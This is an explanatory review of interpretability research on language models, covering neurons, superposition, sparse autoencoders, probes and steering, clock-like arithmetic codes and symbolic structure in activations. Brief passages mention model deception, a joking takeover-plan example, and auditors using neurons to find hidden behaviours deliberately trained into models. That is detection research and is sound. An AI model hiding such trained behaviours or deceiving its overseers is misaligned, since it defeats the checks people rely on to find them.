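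In Hindustan Times, Nanda uses a deliberately silly example to show how correct labels for single neurons can miss what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but neither would hint at the plan. A network with hundreds of thousands of neurons has tens of billions of pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody could check them all individually.

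Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people have taken his claims too far, that he hasn't solved the whole problem, and that it is still unclear how much depends on neurons acting together. But he expects the work to get easier, as a crossword does, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He even suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding one suspected thing in it, such as deception. Deception is a human category, and a model's deceptive behaviour may depend on many smaller parts that nobody would think to look for until they understood the parts around them.

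The way networks store facts gives some idea of how readable combinations of units are. Earlier researchers had found that a network spreads a single fact across many neurons, which seemed to make it unreadable. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Similarly, in Hinton's family-tree network, the answer to one question depended on units for nationality, generation and branch. Such facts are an easy case, though, because researchers know the right answer and can tell which concepts ought to be relevant. They would have no such guide for a plan that nobody suspects.

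A more practical test is whether single neurons help someone find something specific. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by their effect on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a program trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

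## Are the directions found in activation space the network's own vocabulary?

Even if almost every neuron in a language model had one main job, as Cammarata argues, people would still have to interpret the residual stream, the long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds its results to. Neurons have a special status because the network applies a cut-off function to each one separately. The entries of the residual stream have no such status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the vectors that stand for words. If one mixed the entries of every vector by a fixed formula and built the reverse of that formula into the weights that read them, the network would give the same outputs, but each entry would stand for something else. A reader therefore has to look for meaningful combinations of entries.

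### One concept, many units

A direction is a weighted combination of this kind. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and a researcher reads it along the direction (0.6, 0.8) by multiplying the first entry by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results. The vector (3, 4) gives 5, and the vector (4, −3) gives 0. The second vector has the larger first entry but the lower result, so the first entry alone would be a poor guide to whatever the direction tracks.

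According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions. When several features are present, the activation vector h is the sum of their directions w, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

An early sign that networks represent concepts as directions came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also see a reason to expect this. Networks mostly multiply and add, so a unit in the next layer can read any direction with a single set of weights. The hypothesis allows a network to use any calculation, however complicated, to work out how strongly each concept is present.

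Some features may not fit this picture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so specifying a day takes two numbers. Replacing this part of the activation vector changed the models' answers to questions about days. But Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can also form a circle by representing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, in only a few units. The circle is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has one circular feature or several features, each with its own direction.

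### Five features in two units

A layer of two units has only two directions at right angles to each other, so it could hold only two features if features could not overlap. Superposition would let it hold more, but they would interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to see whether training produces superposition.

The input x is a list of feature strengths, each of which is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden units, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

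x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying the hidden units' values by Wᵀ gives their dot product with each direction, b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the output x′ and the input x. Because the researchers invented the features, they could check exactly which ones the network kept.

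A network with two hidden units had five features to represent. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it kept all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

An active feature also changes the readings of the other features, by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions. The effect is 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees. The table gives the readings for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

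| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 active, before bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 active, after bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 active, before bias | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 active, after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its neighbours 2 and 5 also give weak positive readings, which researchers call interference. The bias cancels these, and ReLU removes the negative readings. The bias also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, but the network can correct this by lengthening its directions. If they are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, feature 1 reads about 1 and the others 0. This correction is exact only at full strength, so a feature at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

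The directions of features 1 and 3 lie on either side of feature 2's direction, and their sum points exactly along it. When both are active, the readout therefore shows feature 2, which is absent, instead of the two that are present. Such errors matter little if features are rarely active. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, independently, nine in ten of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one.

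The toy network shows that training can produce superposition when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy. A unit can also respond to two unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two units and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles. They cite better evidence from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who studied the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models. The sum of three neurons' activations distinguished one compound word almost perfectly from phrases that shared part of it, although such neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that the layer held more features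 than neurons.

### Starting from human words

The most direct way to find a direction is to start from a concept that people have already named. For example, a researcher collects cheerful and gloomy reviews, runs them through the model and subtracts one average activation vector from the other:

v = average(h, cheerful) − average(h, gloomy)

The result, v, is a concept vector. A linear probe is slightly more elaborate and fits weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c predicts which group a text belongs to. Either method gives a direction that can detect the concept in new text. To test whether the direction affects what the model does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations, h + εv, and see whether the model writes more cheerfully.

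*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, does this on a large scale. At each layer, a program learns to separate positive from negative examples of a concept, which gives one steering vector per layer. The researchers extracted 512 concepts and found that larger models were easier to steer. Human concepts therefore seem to remain useful for steering models as they grow. But people chose all 512 concepts, so the result doesn't show whether the larger models have other directions that nobody thought to look for.

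A concept can also be readable but hard to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) traces this to the last step of a language model, which converts activations into a score for each possible next token. This step is approximately linear, so adding a direction changes the scores by roughly what that direction would produce on its own. Steering works if this raises the scores of words that express the concept, but the effect is unpredictable if the scores of unrelated words rise instead. A measure of how accessible a concept is to this step predicted the effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Steering along the directions of some concepts did nothing, even though those concepts were present in the activations.

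A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the property it detects because, as Shi and colleagues note, even networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable. A linear probe can also do poorly on a feature that is present. If two rare features share one unit, with one pushing it up and the other down, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout captures only half the variation in each.

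### Starting from the network

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder proposes the directions first, and people label them afterwards. It is a second network, trained on the activation vectors of the first, that learns a dictionary of many more directions than there are units. For each activation vector h, it decides how strongly each dictionary entry is active and adds up the entries' directions:

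fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here eᵢ holds the weights that detect entry i, and dᵢ is the entry's direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise this loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises every active entry in proportion to its strength, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from few entries. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and using few entries. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the result, by halving every f and doubling every direction. Neither term depends on meaning or human language. Researchers hope that if the network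 adds up a few features at a time, the autoencoder will minimise the loss by finding those features.

Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

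One entry in that dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, and it responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It was also the most active entry on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers had chosen it based on what activates the entry, and it also predicted the entry's effect on the output. They picked this entry and a few others because they were straightforward to interpret, so these examples are weak evidence about a typical entry.

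The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept that has no entry, perhaps by combining broader ones. The dictionary's size therefore reflects the researchers' budget more than the number of concepts in the model.

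### How the tool shapes the entries

In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, one "San Francisco" entry at the smallest size became two at the middle size and eleven at the largest. If the entries were the network's own vocabulary, one might expect a larger dictionary to keep the smaller one's entries and add new ones rather than split the old ones. The finer entries could be real distinctions in the model that the smaller dictionary had no room for, but entries can also split when the data have no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from only two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 random entries achieved a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary, because with more entries to choose from, each data point can be described with less activity.

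The sparsity term can also distort an entry that looks correct. Suppose a network has one feature for words starting with "s" and another for the word "short", with directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1 at right angles. An autoencoder with the same two entries would activate both on "short", for a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can rebuild the same vector with a smaller penalty by changing the second entry's direction to w₁ + w₂ and keeping the first entry inactive on "short". The penalty is then the length of w₁ + w₂, which is √2, or about 1.41. The first entry now responds to words starting with "s", except "short".

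Chanin and colleagues found a case of this, which they call absorption, in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One entry activated on other words starting with "s" but not on "short". Switching off the entry for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, so that entry was carrying the first-letter information. A reader who saw only the texts that activated the first entry would have labelled it "starts with s" and could not have noticed the exception.

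The entries an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, runs with dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them. Agreement between runs depends on the autoencoder's design and size. Autoencoders with the loss above were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries (Top-K). Leask and colleagues, whom Shi and colleagues cite, found a close match for 94% of entries in a much smaller dictionary.

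*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, the entries that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable entries mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered the same small regions of activation space in each run. For these entries, the region seems to be a property of the network, while the choice of directions within it depends on the run, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes.

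### Readable entries in untrained networks

Another way to separate the network's contribution from the tool's is to apply the tool to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions. A language model then labelled a sample of 100 entries from each autoencoder. To score a label, they gave the language model passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry.

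In many settings, the scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector scored near chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks scored well because any given word is rare in text, and a random network may preserve or even sharpen that sparse pattern as it passes its input along. An entry that responds only to one word would then be easy to find and label.

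The scores didn't measure how abstract the entries were. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract than a word. In the random networks, entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore blame the scoring methods and say their result doesn't mean that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained networks.

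People are also easily convinced that a direction is meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction in BERT, an earlier language model. People found a pattern for 80% of the single units and 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

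Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network, fixing its directions at their random starting values and training only the rest of the autoencoder on activations from a real model. The labels of the dictionary's entries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and the two autoencoders did equally well in a test of editing facts at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

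Other tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. Researchers know in detail how GPT-2 small works out which of two people a sentence should mention next. Makelov and colleagues tried to change the model's choice by editing a few dictionary entries, and found that this worked much worse with a dictionary of fixed random directions than with a trained one.

Chess gives an even clearer comparison, because the position on the board is known. A network trained to continue written records of games has to keep track of the pieces. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well single dictionary entries indicated facts about the board. Their best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from a network with random weights, so training made a clear difference. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed much of the information about the board in the network's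 activations.

### The letter study

First letters are a useful test of how closely dictionary entries match human concepts, because there is no doubt about which tokens start with "b". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using almost 169,000 tokens and 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they looked for the entry that responded to the fewest tokens while covering at least 70% of those that start with the letter.

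Only 5% of the 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter gave an entry that roughly matched the human concept. The most common result, in 55% of pairs, was an entry that covered almost all the tokens that start with the letter but responded to 2.7 times as many tokens as start with it. The share of rough matches was still 5% when the researchers instead chose the entry with the best overall match.

The extra tokens often had the letter in second place. A letter's entry responded to 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place, but to only 3% to 27% of tokens with the letter in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "the letter near the start". This label is also approximate, since their examples of extra tokens for "b" are getBean and listBox, where the "b" is the fourth or fifth letter but starts the second word.

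They also asked a language model to write a short rule for each entry. Its rule for "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, so a rule that was far too broad lost few points.

Some of the mismatch comes from Gemma, which seems to represent the first letter of some words only weakly. The tokens that an entry missed were mostly non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". A probe trained on first letters also did badly on these tokens. In the most common group of pairs, it correctly classified about 97% of the letter's tokens that the entry covered and about 36% of those the entry missed.

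The autoencoder's settings also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of a dictionary of about 65,000 entries that allowed different numbers of entries to be active at once. With 40 active entries, more specific entries had absorbed 35% of a letter's tokens. With 160, the specific entries were mostly nested within the entry for the letter. With 640, the entry for one letter responded, on average, to at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. The network was the same each time, so someone who saw only one version could have concluded, depending on which one, that Gemma's letter concepts were full of gaps, nested or mixed up.

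### Simpler tools and the defence of dictionaries

Dictionaries usually don't outperform simpler methods on concepts that people have already named. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and that differences of averages and linear probes did better than dictionary entries. The dictionaries were also uncompetitive at steering, where the alternatives included prompting the model. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions in which a ready-made dictionary might help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. A standard probe was better on average in every condition, and adding dictionary entries to a set of other methods did not consistently improve the results.

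The main reply is that these tests start from a concept that a person has already named, a step that dictionaries were meant to make unnecessary. Someone has to think of cheerfulness before building a probe for it, while a dictionary can turn up candidate concepts that nobody listed. Dictionaries also do better than some other methods that need no human list. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that dictionary entries were easier to label, and better at picking out concepts, than neurons or the directions in which activations vary most. Later work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues makes the comparison with neurons less secure.

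Dictionaries may also give shorter explanations than neurons do. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 dictionary entries accounted for most of the model's behavior on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the calculation also included the part of the activations that the dictionaries did not reconstruct, and removing that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the short explanation depended on something nobody had interpreted.

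Defenders can also point to improved designs. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary in nested parts, so that the first few entries have to rebuild the activations without the rest. This discourages a specific entry from taking over part of a general one. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption of first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. However, the nesting is the researchers' idea of how concepts are organised, and the design did no better than others on board games, where the right answers are known.

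Shi and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the method of finding features, and leave open whether networks store features as overlapping directions. Absorption, for example, occurs even when two directions are at right angles and there is no superposition. Paulo and Belrose take a more modest position than either side. They treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that it lists the features the network "truly" uses.

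Two tests could support a stronger claim for some entries. An entry that appears in dictionaries trained from different starting weights and at different sizes is unlikely to be an accident of one run. If changing the entry also alters the model's output in the way its label predicts, the network is using something close to what the label describes. The Golden Gate Bridge entry passed the second test, and the stable entries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* passed part of the first. Applying both tests to the same entries would show how much of a dictionary is the network's own, though entries that pass could still be as hard to put into words as "the letter near the start".

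## Do the vectors contain rules and structured symbols that people can recover?

A label such as "the letter near the start" describes when a dictionary entry is active, but not what the network calculates with it. Fully reading a network means recovering the calculation as well, as with the two hidden units that detected symmetrical rows in 1986. Researchers have done this for a few small networks whose activations looked meaningless until someone found the right mathematical description.

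### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7, just as 9 + 5 is 2 on an ordinary clock. The network had 512 hidden units in its main layer. Each number had its own input unit, so the input didn't show that 5 comes just before 6. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but nearly all the others wrong. It learned to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 sweeps through the training pairs, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

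Nanda and colleagues found a clue to what the network had learned when they plotted one hidden unit's activation for every pair of inputs. The activation rose and fell at regular intervals as the numbers increased. They applied the Fourier transform, the standard tool for such patterns, to the vectors that stand for the 113 numbers. It rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those.

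The rule they recovered turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a goes to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. With k = 14, adding 1 to the number moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. The network stores the point as two quantities, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with identities from school trigonometry:

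cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every cosine is 1 for the right answer. A single frequency would be unreliable, because an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 on the wave with k = 14. But the same wrong answer gets −0.99 on the wave with k = 35, so the right answer has a clearly higher sum.

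A formula might describe the activations without being what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by replacing or removing parts of the network's computation. They closely approximated 433 of the 512 hidden units with expressions that each used a single frequency. Replacing those units' activations with values from the expressions raised the network's error by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores seriously hurt the network's performance. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, so the part of the scores that the rule leaves out was mostly noise.

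Knowing the rule also let them detect progress that the network's answers didn't reveal. They took copies saved during training and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies. The rule formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 sweeps, while the network's error on new pairs hardly changed.

The analysis took a great deal of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, and it explains one network on one task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work on the same problem. Researchers named this rule the "Clock" and found that other training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. So even someone who knows one rule that solves the task still has to examine each network.

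The recovery also depended on choosing the right tool. Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock face, but after the same Fourier transform their codes seemed to use all frequencies at once, and researchers suspected a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the transform. When the clock has a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number. With 7 hours and the number 3, for example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform that follows the exponents instead of the numbers, the network's code becomes sparse and its hidden units fall into groups by frequency. This is a stronger form of Hinton's point about vocabularies, since the same code looked jumbled under one transform and simple under another, and people already knew both.

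### Days and months

Large language models also represent some concepts as points on a circle, such as the days of the week in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles by grouping sparse-autoencoder entries that point in similar directions and plotting what each group contributes to the activations. In GPT-2, other groups formed circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

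To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about days. Mistral 7B got 125 right about months and 31 about days. Both failed when the same kind of sum appeared as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 on a clock with 7 hours. The researchers then moved the day's point on the circle to where another day would be and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, although it has the circle, so finding the circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

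Moving the point also doesn't show how a model calculates. It changes which day the model starts from, but the model could read off that day and then count forward by some other method. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues suggesting that Llama can do this, using ordinary base-10 addition to reason about days and months.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the circle have any meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the point towards Sunday, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift it by similar amounts. When they moved the point halfway to the next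 day, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. As a sentence became less definite about whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, the point moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, rather than moving into the gap between them.

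They conclude that the code consists of seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that days are discrete anyway, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently. The smooth ring came partly from the researchers, who had drawn a curve through seven points and assumed that every point along it had a meaning.

### Cats, dogs and the binding problem

The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words are arranged. If an activation vector is just a sum of directions, as the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis holds, that arrangement is lost. The vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same total in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical codes, as would 7 − 4 and 4 − 7. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because a system has to bind each item to its place.

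One solution is to give every combination its own direction, with one for cats as the subject and another for cats as the object. But then the network needs a separate code for every word in every position, and what it learns about cats as subjects doesn't carry over to cats as objects.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It divides a structure into fillers, which are the elements, and roles, which are their positions. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind them, one multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r, an operation written f ⊗ r. For example, (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 3) gives a table with 2 and 6 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables. In the version that McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky use in their 2026 study,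 a set of weights W and a constant b then turn this sum into an ordinary activation vector:

code = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

A small example with pairs of letters shows how such a code can be orderly and still look like nonsense. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, and let the two roles be the first and second slots of a two-entry list. Then CA is [3, 1] and AC is [1, 3], which are easy to read. The weights W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with b set to zero, replace the two entries with their sum and their difference.

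| Pair | Before W | After W |
|---|---|---|
| CA | [3, 1] | [4, 2] |
| AC | [1, 3] | [4, −2] |
| BB | [2, 2] | [4, 0] |

The letters are no longer visible. Someone studying only the first unit would see the same value, 4, for three pairs with little in common, and might call the unit polysemantic. But the next layer of the network can undo the mixing with a single set of weights. Half the sum of the two entries gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second. For [4, 2] these are 3 and 1, which is CA. Real codes have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody knows W in advance.

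### Replacing the code with a formula

Smolensky described how to design a network that holds symbols. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn the same arrangement through training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a trained network and a guess about the roles. A second model computes the formula above, and training adjusts its fillers, roles, W and b to bring its codes as close as possible to the network's own. The researchers then feed the second model's codes to the rest of the original network and count how often it still produces the whole correct output.

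They began with networks that reverse a list of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half writes the reversed list from it. When the formula gave each letter a role that combined its position from the left with its position from the right, the network produced the correct list at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Positions from the right alone did nearly as well. Positions from the left alone did badly, although they are enough to specify the list. This makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first.

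The failures matter because a method that could fit anything would not be evidence of structure. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, compared with 21 for the combined positions, and still did worse. The formula also requires strict relations between codes that a trained network's codes need not satisfy. For example, with roles counted from the left, the code for QMZ, minus the code for QS, plus the code for VS, must equal the code for VMZ.

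McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network on three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving). Of the twelve averages for the combined positions, eleven were above 99% and the lowest was 97.3%. A formula with no positions failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well when they trained networks to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant.

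### Seven language models

For language models, they first studied the vector at the full stop that ends a sentence or list, which could hold a summary of what came before. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from this vector, then gave it the formula's version of the vector instead. They did this for seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder recovered every word in order from either version for all seven models. For lists of three to five nouns, the decoder did about as well with the formula's vectors as with the models' own.

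With more complicated sentences, the decoder did better on the formula's vectors than on the model's. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors have the symbolic structure in a noisy form and that the formula supplies a clean one. The decoder was trained only on the model's vectors, so some of the structure must be there. But the formula starts from the actual words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's vector has lost, and the 96% is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's vector contains.

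This experiment also can't show that the language models use the structure, because a newly trained decoder did the reading. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b itself on six tasks in four domains. The tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short computer programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence, including putting it into the passive. The researchers left the model's vectors for the instructions and worked examples unchanged, replaced its vectors for the rest of the prompt with codes from the formula at all 25 layers, and let the model write the answer.

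Each word's code also had to include the earlier words, with roles that specified the positions of both the earlier word and the current one. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of what it achieved with its own vectors, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. The model gets only 76% of syllogisms right with its own vectors, so the formula reproduces the limits of its ability as well as its successes. The experiments cover only one model because they took over 3,000 hours of processor time.

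### Moving "clever" to another noun

If the code is a sum of bound pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. To change the third letter of QMZ to U, McCoy and colleagues took the network's code, subtracted the formula's code for "Z in third place" and added the formula's code for "U in third place". The networks that worked on lists then behaved almost perfectly as if the letter had been U.

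The same method can move a word without changing it. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add "clever" as an adjective of the object. GPT-OSS-20b then continues as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In a task where the model puts sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective between the nouns worked 98% of the time and moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

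The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only its vector. To move a word, they also had to edit the vectors of the words after it, or the success rate dropped substantially. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in one vector and the structure of the sentence across many. A reader who examined the vectors one at a time could identify every word and still miss how the model arranges them.

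A simpler explanation is that the edits move a word from one position to another, such as from fifth to eighth, without involving grammar. This is plausible because roles based only on word order had done almost as well as grammatical ones in the language tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of sentences in which the same adjective moves between the same two positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, either edit should work on either sentence.

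In five of the eight versions of the test, the wrong edits worked at most 7% of the time and the right ones at least 94% of the time. In the least clear version, which involved relative clauses, the wrong edits worked 39% and 61% of the time. The model seems to encode grammatical position along with some word order, in proportions that vary by construction.

### Words in places the formula hadn't seen

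A sufficiently flexible formula could succeed on familiar sentences by learning one code for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated code for "scientist as object". McCoy and colleagues showed that this danger is real by building two networks whose inner workings they knew. One bound fillers to roles systematically, and the other had a random code for each filler-role pair. DISCOVER reproduced both almost perfectly.

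McCoy and colleagues also withheld some pairs while training the formula. For example, the training sentences might include "scientist" only in positions other than subject, and the formula would then have to produce the code for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. It could do this for the systematic network but not for the random one. As a demanding baseline, they used the success rate of assigning the correct leftover words to positions at random, which is 1/n! for n unseen pairs, or one in six for three pairs.

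The formula beat this baseline for almost all the networks tested. It did so for the vectors at full stops in all seven language models and on five of GPT-OSS-20b's six tasks. On the examples used to tune the method, with two unseen pairs, its codes led GPT-OSS-20b to the right answer 94% of the time for syllogisms and essentially always for the programs and the English sentences. For arithmetic, they did so only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. So there is no good evidence that the model binds numbers to places in a general way in arithmetic, even though the formula matched the model to within a few points on familiar pairs.

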